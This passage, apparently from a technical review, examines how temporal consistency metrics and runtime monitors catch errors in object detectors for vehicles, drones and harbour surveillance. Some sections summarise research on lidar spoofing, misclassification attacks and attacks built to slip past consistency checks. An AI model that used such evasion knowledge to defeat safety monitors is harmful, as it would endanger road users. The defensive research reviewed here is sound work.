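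Tung and colleagues argue that consistent misses are easier to investigate than intermittent ones. If a collision-prevention system always misses the same 5% of objects, developers can look for what those objects have in common. For a vehicle on the road, though, consistent misses are worse, because a tracker can bridge only short gaps in detection.

### Toggles and recall

Call it a toggle when the detector finds a visible object in one of two neighbouring frames and misses it in the other. Suppose that in each frame the detector finds every visible object with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the other frames. Then *p* is its recall. The detector can find the object and then miss it, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or miss it and then find it, with the same probability. The expected share of frame pairs with a toggle is therefore

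2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a detector finds an object in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the detection appears or disappears is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% at both *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, because a detector that finds an object in one frame out of ten toggles as often as one that misses it in one frame out of ten. The share peaks at 50% when *p* = 0.5 and is zero for a detector that finds everything or nothing. *ReferEverything* (2024) warns of the same problem with its consistency score for video segmentation, in which a model marks an object's pixels instead of drawing a box, since a model that marks nothing gets a perfect score.

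The number of toggles sets a minimum on the number of misses. If the object is visible throughout and the association is correct, every toggle has a miss on one side. Each missed frame can contribute to at most two toggles, one before it and one after, so there are at least half as many misses as toggles. The example car has two toggles and one miss. Toggles do not set a maximum, because a detector can miss an object for a thousand frames in a row and add only two toggles. A consistency of 83.2% therefore means the detector missed at least about 8% of the objects, and it may have missed far more.

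### Misses that last several frames

Real misses are rarely independent. A person in dark clothes against a dark wall will be just as hard to detect a thirtieth of a second later. Each miss produces two toggles, one at its start and one at its end, so if misses last *L* frames on average, the share of pairs with a toggle is 2(1 − *p*)/*L*. Independent misses last 1/*p* frames on average, which gives the earlier formula.

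| Recall | Toggles, independent misses | Toggles, misses of 10 frames on average | Toggles, misses of 30 frames on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 18% | 6% |

A detector with a recall of 0.7 and ten-frame misses switches between detecting and missing an object a third as often as one with a recall of 0.9 and independent misses. The best consistency that Tung and colleagues measured, 97.1%, would fit a recall of 98.5% if misses were independent and 85.5% if they lasted ten frames on average. The same detector can also seem more consistent at a higher frame rate, because a half-second miss lasts 5 frames at 10 Hz and 15 frames at 30 Hz.

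*A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) gives evidence that long misses are common. It measures how many frames pass before a detector first finds a new object. It starts from the same assumption of a constant *p*, under which the expected delay is 1/*p* − 1 frames. The delays of the R-FCN detector roughly followed the predicted pattern, except that far more objects than expected had extremely long delays. These "hard instances" lower recall a great deal but hardly toggle. In the extreme case, a detector that always finds the same nine of ten objects has a recall of 0.9 and no toggles.

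Accuracy scores don't show how misses are spread over time either. As Mao and colleagues point out, a detector that finds an object only in the second half of the frames where it appears gets the same mean average precision as one that finds it in every other frame. If the object is visible for 30 frames, the first detector switches once between missing and finding it, and the second switches 29 times.

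*Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event cameras, separates these cases by measuring the average length of an unbroken run of detections and the length of the longest run of misses. It divides both by the time for which the labels show the object. If the detector never finds an object, the second measure is 1, the worst possible value.

### Stability metrics

*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) defines a fragment error based on how often each object switches between detected and missed. It divides the number of switches by the number of pairs of consecutive frames in the object's track, then averages the result over all objects. Zhang and Wang note that the error is lowest when the detector always finds an object or never does.

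Two further terms measure how much a detected box jitters around the labelled one, the first in position and the second in size and shape. Jitter matters because driver-assistance systems estimate the time to a collision from how quickly a box changes. Both terms are standard deviations, so a box that is always a fifth of the object's width too far left counts as perfectly stable.

Zhang and Wang tested two detectors with eight kinds of post-processing on 16 videos and found a relatively low correlation between accuracy and each of the three stability terms. Some methods mostly improved either accuracy or stability. For example, averaging the detector's boxes with a tracker's made them steadier but hardly more accurate. Averaging overlapping boxes within a frame improved both accuracy and stability.

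Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, developed a Stability Index for detectors that output three-dimensional boxes. It compares an object's boxes in two frames 0.5 seconds apart, after using the labels to remove the object's real movement:

SI = *S*(confidence) × [*S*(position) + *S*(size) + *S*(heading)] / 3

Each *S* lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means no change. If an object is present in both frames but the detector misses it in one or both, the index is 0. An object that the detector never finds therefore gets the worst score, whereas pairwise consistency gives it the best.

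Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset. Across the detectors in their table, the correlation between their stability index and their accuracy score (average precision weighted by heading error) is 0.83 for vehicles, 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cyclists. These figures suggest that stability and accuracy are related, although the paper concludes that they have no evident correlation. The vehicle figure rises to 0.96 without TransFusion, the only detector that does not rely on lidar alone. Some of this correlation is built in, because missed objects score zero. But the detectors in Tung and colleagues' study followed the same pattern under a metric that does not penalise objects missed in both frames.

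The correlation can break down when developers train for stability directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector called CenterPoint with an extra penalty whenever its errors on the same object differed between two frames. The results for pedestrians were:

| Version of CenterPoint | Accuracy | Stability Index |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Penalty within a single frame, altered in two ways | 70.18 | 71.87 |
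| Penalty across up to 16 frames | 67.82 | 73.14 |

Both versions with the penalty detected vehicles more accurately than the original. But the most stable version was the worst at detecting pedestrians, so a developer who looked only at stability would have chosen it.

### Ranking detectors without labels

Zhang and Wang say that a limitation of their metric is that it needs labelled identities. A developer without labels might still hope to use consistency to choose the better of two detectors.

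Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, tested this idea with altered copies of single images instead of video. They make nine copies with small changes in brightness, blur, noise or colour, run the detector on each, and measure how well the boxes overlap. In a simplified case with one object, the expected agreement between two copies is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1 minus the toggle share above. They prove that the better detector scores higher if both have a *p* above 0.5. The difference between the two scores is

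2(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)

so the ranking reverses whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1. In practice, they avoid rewarding a detector that finds nothing by giving a score of 0 to any two copies without detections.

Manoharan and colleagues compared four pairs of detectors on 1,000 KITTI images. The detector with the better score also had the higher F1 against the labels on 73% to 95% of the images they counted. They counted only 128 to 217 images per pair because they left out every image on which the two detectors differed little on either measure. That selection requires labels, so a developer without them should expect a less reliable ranking. A simpler score, which averaged the overlap of boxes without first matching them, gave the same ranking as F1 on 56% of the images counted, little better than chance.

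*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) estimates a detector's mean average precision from how far its boxes shift when some of the network's internal features are switched off. The method does not compare frames over time, although missing an object for many frames in a row can reverse the ranking of two detectors even if both find most objects.

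On video without labels, the program also has to work out what moved where. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures how camera movement affects apparent class changes in models that assign a class to every pixel of a drone's video. For one model, 30.25% of pixels changed class between sampled frames when the program compared the same image coordinates. Correcting for the drone's movement with known distances and camera positions reduced this to 26.24%, so about an eighth of the apparent changes came from the camera's movement.

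Most recordings lack such precise data. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026) instead uses optical flow, which estimates each pixel's movement from the images themselves. It reports the resulting consistency score alongside accuracy on labelled images. An error in the optical flow can lower this score even if the model's output is correct.

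### Detectors that reuse earlier frames

The formula for toggles assumed that the detector processes each frame separately, but many newer detectors do not. Camera-based 3D detectors often use queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent one possible object. *CAM3DNet* (2026) stores the 256 highest-confidence queries from each frame and passes them to later frames. *DenseBEV* (2025) adds the objects detected in the previous frame to the current queries. *DQ3D* (2025) also moves each stored object forward by its predicted velocity, and *ExQuery* (2026) passes on each object's position, size, heading and velocity after correcting for ego-motion. The network therefore starts each frame with an estimate of where the objects should be, which partly builds smooth motion into its detections.

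Earlier frames contain real evidence, for example about a car that is now half hidden. When Wang and colleagues gave the detector PV R-CNN four consecutive lidar scans instead of one, its vehicle accuracy rose from 78.33 to 80.51 and its Stability Index from 85.17 to 87.50. Waymo's lidar records ten scans per second, so two frames half a second apart share none of their four scans, and the gain in stability did not come merely from processing the same data twice.

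When a detector reuses its own output, a false detection can help to produce the next one. Suppose a detector without memory reports a car at some spot with probability 0.9 if a car is there and 0.1 if not. One detection multiplies the odds of a real car by 9. If the errors are independent, a second detection multiplies them by 9 again, for a total of 81. Suppose instead that the detector reuses its first detection and repeats it with probability 0.98 if the car is real and 0.6 if not. The second detection then multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.6, or about 1.6, for a total of about 15. The output is more consistent, but the second detection is weaker evidence of a real car. If the detector always copied its previous output, the second detection would add no evidence.

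Detectors without memory also repeat errors, for example when a reflection looks like a car in every frame, so a factor of 81 is optimistic even for them. Memory makes the problem worse because an error can persist after its cause is gone. *DetAny4D* (2025) criticises existing methods for streaming video partly because they propagate and accumulate errors.

*PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that passes queries forward only within a window of frames and keeps no memory between windows, which limits how far an error can travel. The paper reports a record score on the nuScenes test set, so accuracy does not seem to require a permanent memory. Overlapping windows still share images, so their outputs are not fully independent. A developer could test a detector that does have a memory by clearing the memory before a frame and running that frame again. If a car then disappears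 from the output, its detection in that frame depended on the earlier frames.

Reusing earlier frames can also delay the detection of new objects. Mao and colleagues tested a method that runs the full network only on occasional key frames and uses optical flow to fill in the frames between them. With one key frame in ten, it had a higher mean average precision than an ordinary detector trained for half the usual time (0.613 compared with 0.567), but a slightly longer average delay (11.6 frames compared with 11.2). Delay has little effect on either mean average precision or the number of toggles. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from another detector's output, the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames, but mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, and a late start adds at most one toggle per object.

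Rules applied after detection have similar effects. The flicker rule of Taherin and colleagues fills gaps of one or two frames, and a consistency metric then counts those frames as detections, although the detector found nothing in them. *WASABI* (2026) stabilises a model's output about traffic lanes, which reduced toggles in the connections between lanes by 63%. Removing its tracking step raised the toggle rate slightly, from 0.00134 to 0.00142. It also raised the F1 score for detecting lanes from 0.412 to 0.422, because that step withholds each new lane until it has matched the lane three times in a row.

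## Experiments with injected faults and attacks

A researcher who alters a recording knows which object in which frame is wrong. A check's detection rate is the share of introduced errors it flags in the altered frames, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags in the untouched frames. But the researcher also chooses the kind of error, and a high detection rate for one kind is little evidence about another. Most of the experiments below come from security research, so they use errors that an attacker would want to cause.

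### A car without a history

A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. Someone who sends it false reflections can make a detector report a car on an empty road, and the vehicle may then brake hard. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, developed a check for such ghost objects, called 3D-TC2. It relies on the fact that a real car a few metres ahead was almost always visible in earlier frames too. The check has three steps:

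1. **Prediction.** A neural network called MotionNet takes the previous 20 lidar frames and predicts the current one as a map seen from above. It labels each small cell of the map as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background. Meanwhile, an ordinary detector processes the current frame and returns three-dimensional boxes.
2. **Alignment.** The program flattens the boxes and lays them over the map.
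3. **Comparison.** The program counts the cell labels inside each box. If the most common label differs from the detector's class, it flags the object.

A real car's box should contain mostly "vehicle" cells. A car that exists only in the current frame is absent from the previous 20, so its box should contain mostly background. The program never links boxes between frames, which avoids the identity errors that caused several false violations in the six KITTI frames.

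You et al. tested the check on ten driving scenes from nuScenes. They added one false car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 frames, then ran two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

| False object | Detector | False objects the detector reported | Share of these that 3D-TC2 flagged | "Recall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PointPillars | 353 of 362 | 98.6% | 91.8% |
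| Car | SECOND | 349 of 362 | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Pedestrian | PointPillars | 325 of 362 | 56.9% | 76.9% |
| Pedestrian | SECOND | 158 of 362 | 47.5% | 77.1% |
| Cyclist | PointPillars | 341 of 362 | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Cyclist | SECOND | 343 of 362 | 45.8% | 93.8% |

The fourth column already gives recall in the usual sense, but You and colleagues use the word for how well the check identifies both false and real objects. They give no formula. It may be the share of all cars, false and real, that the check judged correctly. If so, the check judged 98.6% of the false cars correctly but only 91.8% of all cars, which means it wrongly flagged more than 8% of the real ones. A street with ten cars in view would then produce almost one false alarm per frame.

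The cyclist figures do not fit this interpretation. In unaltered frames, only 1.2% of the map cells inside PointPillars' nearby cyclist boxes had the label "bike", so the check probably flags nearly every real cyclist. It would then flag most false cyclists too, so the 95.0% is not evidence that the check can tell real cyclists from false ones. The actual false-alarm rate is unclear for all three classes.

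You et al. attribute the poor results for small objects to MotionNet, which classifies only about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. This would explain false alarms about real people, but it is a less convincing explanation for missed ghosts, because MotionNet has nothing to misclassify when a false pedestrian has no history.

The reported speed of 41 frames per second also depends on the detector. MotionNet takes 19 milliseconds and the comparison takes 5, while PointPillars takes 16 and runs in parallel with MotionNet. The networks' times come from earlier papers. With SECOND as the detector, which takes 50 milliseconds, the speed would fall to about 18 frames per second, slightly below the nuScenes lidar's rate of about 20.

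The most important limit is that You and colleagues injected each object into a single frame. The 20 frames before it were always clean, so the experiment tests only whether the check detects a ghost when it first appears. If a ghost lasted for several frames, MotionNet's input would contain it too, and You and colleagues leave this case to future work.

A child who steps out from between parked cars has no history either. You et al. advise that the vehicle should prioritize avoiding a collision when the check is wrong. But the vehicle cannot distinguish false alarms from correct ones, so it would have to brake for every flagged object, and the check would no longer prevent needless braking. They also suggest using the check to search recordings after an incident, which avoids this problem.

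### Comparing an object's class with its movement

The stable-class relation cannot find a wrong class that never changes. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which can find some of these errors. If a detector labels a car "person" in every frame, the track still shows a box that moves and changes size like a car's. PercepGuard infers a class from the track and raises an alarm if it differs from the detector's label. It also uses context, such as the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera, which makes the check harder to deceive.

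On recorded and simulated data, PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks designed to account for the defence, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In physical experiments, it detected 96% of attacks on average.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for everyday driving. Suppose PercepGuard's 99% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate apply to each tracked object, and one object in a thousand has the wrong class. Among 100,000 objects, PercepGuard would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Experiments with injected errors cannot measure this percentage for real traffic, because the researchers decide how common the errors are.

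*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested PercepGuard on errors in the detected boxes rather than the class. In its scenes, slightly wrong boxes around a parked car lead the approaching vehicle to predict that the car will pull out in front of it. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 such scenes. Man and colleagues designed it to detect misclassification, so this result doesn't contradict their 99% figure, but it does show that the figure can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of error.

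Lou and colleagues propose a check on the car's heading instead. A car can turn only while it rolls, so its heading can change between two frames by at most

Δ*h* = *v*Δ*t* tan(*θ*) / *L*

where *v* is the speed, Δ*t* the time between frames, *θ* the largest steering angle and *L* the distance between the axles. With their values of 1 radian and 2.5 m, a car at 5 m/s can turn by at most 18 degrees in a tenth of a second. A heading that reverses from one frame to the next is far beyond this limit.

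This check flagged a scene if at least two frames broke the limit, and it flagged 178 of the same 400 scenes. When Lou and colleagues replaced the suspicious values with ones predicted from the car's earlier movement, the collision rate in their scenes fell from 40% to 25%. All 400 scenes contained an attack, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. For a parked car the limit is close to zero, and ordinary noise in the detector's heading estimate might break it often.

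In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that use a camera to follow a person. They designed the errors they caused to be consistent over time. They report that these errors can get past current consistency checks, although such checks can detect earlier attacks on trackers. A detection rate therefore depends on whether the attack was designed with the check in mind.

### Class from a camera, motion from radar

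PercepGuard takes both the class and the motion from the same camera, so a disturbance of the image can affect both sides of the comparison. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) uses separate sensors in a harbour to recognise a hostile uncrewed boat disguised as an ordinary one. A camera on shore supplies the boat's class, and radar supplies its motion.

Reifschneider sets two limits for each class, one on the vessel's speed and one on how quickly it approaches the protected site (its closing rate). The limits come entirely from harmless traffic, using one week of position reports from vessels along the US coast in place of radar data. Because no recordings of real attacks are publicly available, Reifschneider took real approaches by harmless vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated run towards the site.

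The table shows results for boats that the camera labels as pleasure craft and that begin a direct run within 4 nautical miles of the site.

| Check | Flagged at 15 knots | Flagged at 20 knots | False alarms, all harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.5% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| Closing rate | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.3% |
| Closing rate, same limit for every class | 91.3% | 90.3% | 5.1% |

The speed check does badly because many real pleasure craft travel at 15 or 20 knots. Few of them head straight for a berth at that speed, so the closing rate is more informative. If vessels that break either limit are flagged as suspicious, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% overall but 12.3% for pleasure craft, the class that a fast hostile boat would most plausibly imitate.

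Replacing the separate limits for each class with a common one lowered the detection rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so most of the detection comes from the motion itself and not from comparing it with the class. For boats labelled as sailing vessels, detection fell from nine out of nine to zero, but those nine cases came from only five real trips.

Reifschneider also tried statistical models that learn normal movement from several properties at once. The best one flagged about 80% of the runs at 15 and 20 knots, and two others flagged 12% or fewer. A single well-chosen limit worked better than these models, although in the driving data of Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, learned likelihoods had found errors that simple rules missed.

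In a larger set of 121 simulated attacks, the closing-rate check had already flagged 27% of the tracks before the simulated part began. Reifschneider counts these alarms as false because they concern real, harmless movement. Counting every alarm on an altered recording as a success would have included them.

The simulated boats change speed instantly and then hold the new speed. Reifschneider did not test gradual acceleration. Because the limits apply to speed and not to changes in speed, a boat that accelerates slowly would probably still trigger the alarm, but later.

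### Faults in the detector's memory

Hardware can cause errors without any attacker. Computers commonly store each number in a neural network as 32 bits, and radiation or a leaking circuit can flip one of those bits. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors with simulated transient faults, which flip one bit while the detector processes a single image, and permanent faults, which hold one bit at the same value for a whole recording.

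Transient faults silently changed the detections in 0.4% to 4.2% of images, depending on the detector, the data and the location of the fault. The damage was often severe. On a collection of everyday photographs, faults in YOLOv3's intermediate results added an average of 333 false objects to each affected image. The mean confidence score in those images rose from 0.52 to 0.99, so a higher confidence threshold would not have removed the false boxes. Faster R-CNN gained no false objects but lost between 10% and 33% of its correct detections on average.

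Average precision was a poor measure of this damage. In one YOLOv3 test it fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although the faults changed the output for only about 3% of the images. For Faster R-CNN it barely changed, even in a test where 0.7% of the images lost a large share of their correct detections. A continuity check on video should find such faults easily, because hundreds of detections would appear in one frame and vanish in the next, or a third of the correct ones would disappear and return. Qutub and colleagues used separate images for this part and did not test such a check.

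To study permanent faults, Qutub and colleagues ran YOLOv3 on a Lyft driving sequence of 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds at 30 frames per second. They injected 1,000 faults into the intermediate results and 1,000 into the network's weights, one at a time. They counted an error as persistent if it was present in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. Fifteen frames last half a second, which they take as the critical time for reacting to a false object. They allowed up to five frames without the error because a tracker can also bridge short gaps.

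After correction for the bits left out of the experiments, 1.8% of faults in intermediate results and 3% of faults in weights produced a persistent ghost. Persistent misses were much rarer. The 3% comes almost entirely from the highest exponent bit, where a fault turns a small weight into an enormous one. Faults in that bit produced a persistent ghost in 96% of cases, and because it is one of 32 bits, it contributes 0.96/32 = 3.0%. On average these ghosts covered more than 80% of the image, so even a simple limit on the occupied area would catch most of them.

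The 10-of-15 rule applies to pixels rather than objects. Qutub and colleagues merge all the false boxes in a frame into one occupied area, then count how often each pixel, or one within 50 pixels of it, belongs to that area. A different false box could cover the pixel each time, so the result shows that false detections last long enough to affect driving, but not that they form smooth tracks. If the boxes jump around, a motion check would still flag them.

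If a ghost stays in one place, only its first appearance breaks continuity. A ghost present in every frame satisfies the 10-of-15 rule after a third of a second, and from then on its history looks like a parked car's. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm when the ghost first appears, and the vehicle must store that alarm. If the fault is already present when the detector starts up, there are no earlier frames without the ghost, so the monitor has no break in continuity to detect.

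### Detections shared between vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data, so one car can learn about a pedestrian only another car can see. But a faulty or compromised sender can make the receiver detect objects that do not exist. The receiver can check the data against its own sensors only where it has a clear view. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "verification asymmetry", because the most useful information is also the hardest to verify.

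Earlier frames offer some evidence about these hidden areas. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a temporal check for boxes that the receiver cannot confirm well with its own sensors. The program traces each such box back through earlier frames, five by default. A neural network trained on normal movement then compresses and tries to reconstruct the series of box positions. Unusual movement causes a large reconstruction error, and a box that the program cannot trace back all the way adds a fixed penalty. The program combines this result with a comparison against the receiver's own detections, and ignores the sender if the total is too unusual.

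In simulated traffic, under an attack that Tao and colleagues designed themselves, GCP's detections were 6% to 13% more accurate than those of four other defences. Under standard attacks the advantage was below 1%. The abstract gives larger gains, of up to 34.69% and 5% to 8% respectively. All these figures measure the accuracy of the final detections, which rises when the defence removes false objects by ignoring a bad sender and falls when it loses the hidden pedestrian by ignoring an honest one.

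The temporal part of GCP also can't start until the receiver has collected enough frames from a new sender. Until then, the receiver relies on the comparison with its own sensors. At 10 frames per second, collecting five frames takes half a second. Two cars that meet at a blind junction may need each other's data most during that time.

Lin and colleagues developed a similar check, STTrust, which looks for objects that suddenly appear, jump or disappear, and combines this evidence with a level of trust in each sender. They report that it detects over 90% of attacks of a type that two single-frame checks almost always missed. They designed both the attack and the defence, so an independent test could give a different result.

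### Abrupt and smooth errors

Whether a continuity check detects an error depends more on how quickly the error develops than on its size. Suppose a lidar's mount slips and the sensor turns by 1 degree. A pedestrian standing 50 m away then appears 0.87 m to one side. If the mount slips between two frames, the pedestrian's measured position jumps by more than the 0.72 m cap calculated earlier for 10 Hz, and the check raises an alarm. If the mount takes ten seconds to slip, the position shifts by less than 1 cm per frame, well within the position noise, so the check misses the error even though its final size is the same.

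Comparing frames that are further apart helps only if the program knows how the object actually moved. A drift of 0.87 m in ten seconds is suspicious for a parked car, but it could easily be real for a pedestrian, who can walk 15 m in that time.

The experiments fit this pattern: 3D-TC2 and the heading check responded to sudden changes, while PercepGuard rarely flagged boxes that were only slightly wrong.

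PercepGuard and Reifschneider's limits can still catch some errors that stay the same from frame to frame, because they compare the output with what is plausible for the class and not only with the previous frame. They work only if the wrong output is implausible for the assigned class. A car labelled "person" stands out at 50 km/h, but in a slow queue it may move no faster than someone walking.

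## Checking while the system runs

A runtime monitor can use only the current and earlier frames, and it must finish checking each frame before the next arrives. At 10 frames per second, that leaves a tenth of a second. The developers must also decide in advance how the vehicle responds to an alarm.

### Formulas that need only a few frames

The STPL monitor of Hekmatnejad and colleagues works backwards from the end of a complete recording, so it cannot run on a live stream. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that can. Its formulas are written in STQL, a logic closely related to STPL that adds regions and overlaps to TQTL. PerceMon accepts a formula only if it can be evaluated using a fixed number of earlier frames (the history) and a fixed number of later frames (the horizon). These two numbers set the size of a buffer. A formula with a history of ten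 frames and a horizon of two needs a buffer of 13 frames, including the one under evaluation. Each new frame replaces the oldest one, so memory use stays constant however long the vehicle drives.

Some requirements have no fixed horizon, meaning that checking them could take any number of later frames. One example is the rule that an object keeps its class until it disappears, since a car may stay in view for minutes. The developer can rewrite this rule to compare only the current and previous frames, requiring that an object present in both has the same class in both.

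Balakrishnan and colleagues test two formulas that look back one frame. The first is about objects that appear suddenly:

∀id₁. ( (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ id₁ is away from the image edges) ⇒ ⊙ ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7) )

One formula requires every object with a score above 0.8 to have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. It applies only to objects in the current frame, so it cannot detect a loss while the object is missing. If a car vanishes in frame 2 and returns in frame 3 with a score of 0.85, the monitor raises the alarm in frame 3. If the detector never finds the car again, which is more dangerous on the road, the monitor raises no alarm. To catch this case, the developer has to require that every high-scoring object in one frame also exist in the next. This second formula has a horizon of one frame, but the monitor can evaluate it for frame 1 as soon as frame 2 arrives,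 so it raises the alarm at the first miss.

The second formula is meant to require that an object's box overlap its previous box by at least 30%. As printed, it holds if *some* object in the previous frame either has a different identity or has a box that overlaps enough, so it cannot fail when the previous frame contains a different object. Changing "some" to "every" gives the intended check.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both formulas in a driving simulator on the output of a YOLO detector and the DeepSORT tracker, and measured the average time per frame:

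| Objects in view | Sudden appearance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

With ten objects, each check takes less than 1% of the time between frames at 10 Hz. It is less clear how the time grows with more objects. Both formulas compare pairs of objects, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by about four, but from five to ten objects it rose by factors of 39 and 27. For a street with 40 objects, the checks would take about 10 ms if the time quadrupled with each doubling, but around half a second or more if the steeper growth continued, which is too slow for 10 Hz.

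The paper does not report alarm precision, the fraction of alarms that correspond to real detection errors. In one of its test scenes, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crosses the road. A correct detector could violate the first formula there, because a person who steps out from behind a car has no earlier detection.

### Limits learned from training labels

PerceMon's user has to choose every threshold. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that takes some of its limits from the training data's labels instead. It divides KITTI's images into 54 regions and records, for each class and region, the smallest and largest labelled box whose centre lies there. At runtime it flags a detection if the labels never had that class in that region, or if the box's size is outside the recorded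 range. In one example, the detector classified a traffic light as a van, and the monitor flagged it because no labelled van in that region was so small.

The method can also record how objects move between regions, but the location and size checks in the experiments used single frames, so they don't test continuity. Two other checks compare frames. One flags any object that disappears anywhere other than the left or right side of the image, and the other flags any object whose class changes between frames.

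Many trackers link only boxes of the same class, so when a detector changes a car's label to "van", the tracker reports that a car left and a van arrived. Chen and colleagues avoid this by hiding the classes while the boxes are linked, then comparing the classes of linked boxes. Wrong links between neighbouring objects would cause false alarms, so the program can treat every box within a chosen radius of the tracked position as a possible match and raise an alarm only if none of them has the old class.

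If the tracker's error never exceeds the radius, the true match always lies within it, so the check raises no false alarm for an object that the detector finds again with the same class. Chen and colleagues write that the check also guarantees the detection of class switches under this condition, but it can miss them. If the detector changes a car's class to "van" right beside another car, there is no alarm because the second car still has the old class. A larger radius means fewer false alarms and more missed switches. The experiments used a radius of zero.

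Chen and colleagues first altered KITTI labels at random and counted how many of these errors their monitor found. They then ran it on the output of a Faster R-CNN detector for five recordings and inspected the alarms by hand. The last column shows the totals for the five recordings.

| Check | Introduced errors found | False alarms in that test | Alarms on detector output that were real errors |
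|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 27 of 34 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Size | 47 of 50 | 6 | 42 of 50 |
| Disappearance | 109 of 112 | 10 | 486 of 565 |
| Class switch | 180 of 180 | 2 | 153 of 167 |

Disappearances account for almost three quarters of the alarms on real output, and 86% of those alarms were correct. Some of the false ones probably came from occlusion, since the check has no exception for a car that passes behind another in the middle of the image. Chen and colleagues blame the weaker location results on too few training scenes; eleven recordings cannot show every place where a van may legitimately appear.

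The monitor took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per frame on average, depending on the recording, and 0.155 seconds at worst. At 10 Hz, the slowest result would arrive after the next frame. The monitor's own tracker takes up most of that time. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler tracker, or a time limit after which the monitor reports a time-out and moves on. With a time limit, the vehicle would have to distinguish a time-out from a frame that passed the check. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* and report that it found most of the abnormal detections.

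A single unusual label can greatly change the limits in a table of smallest and largest values. *CogSense* (Kwon, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) uses distributions instead. It takes detections already sorted into correct and false ones and plots how common each value of a property, such as the box's size or its ratio of width to height, is in each group. The limits are set where the two curves cross. CogSense also checks, over a window of past frames, whether the object keeps its identity, how far its box departs from its usual size, and how far it strays from its expected path. Kwon and colleagues note that the box of a correctly detected object can change size quickly when the object abruptly approaches or moves away. The size limit is therefore least reliable when detection matters most, such as when a car brakes hard just ahead.

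MarMot, by Ayerdi and colleagues, also works at runtime, but its five relations all compare the current image with an edited copy of itself, not with the previous frame. It uses earlier frames only to smooth the results over time, so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. A network that steered left in one frame and right in the next would pass, as long as it treated each image and its edited copies the same way.

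### Before or after the tracker

Chen and colleagues check the detector's own boxes, so they need a second tracker. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead check the tracker's output, where objects already have identities. This output is also closer to what the rest of the vehicle uses, so an alarm is more likely to matter, but the tracker may already have filled the gaps that the check is meant to find.

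Albireo, a 2026 system by Taherin and colleagues, fills a gap in an object's detections with a predicted box only if the last real detection scored at least 0.5. It does this for at most two detector runs in a row, then drops the object. On dashcam videos with YOLO26x, a recent detector, Albireo filled in at least one object in 61% of the frames in which the detector ran. These were 49% of all frames, because Albireo skips the detector in some frames to save energy.

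Many of the filled-in boxes were right. In a test of the system's components, adding this rule raised average precision from 0.577 to 0.617. Raising the limit from two frames to five or eight lowered accuracy, because outdated boxes stayed in the output. Taherin and colleagues describe the two-frame limit as a short time budget, not a universal number. Their videos have 5 frames per second, so two frames last 0.4 seconds. Five frames last one second, in which a car at 50 km/h moves 14 m.

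Suppose the detector runs on every frame of one of these videos and permanently loses a car. A check on the detector's boxes can raise an alarm 0.2 seconds after the last detection, when the first frame without a box for the car arrives. Albireo's output keeps the car for two more frames, so a check on that output cannot raise an alarm until 0.6 seconds after the detector's last detection. If the detector finds the car again within two frames, the check on Albireo's output finds nothing.

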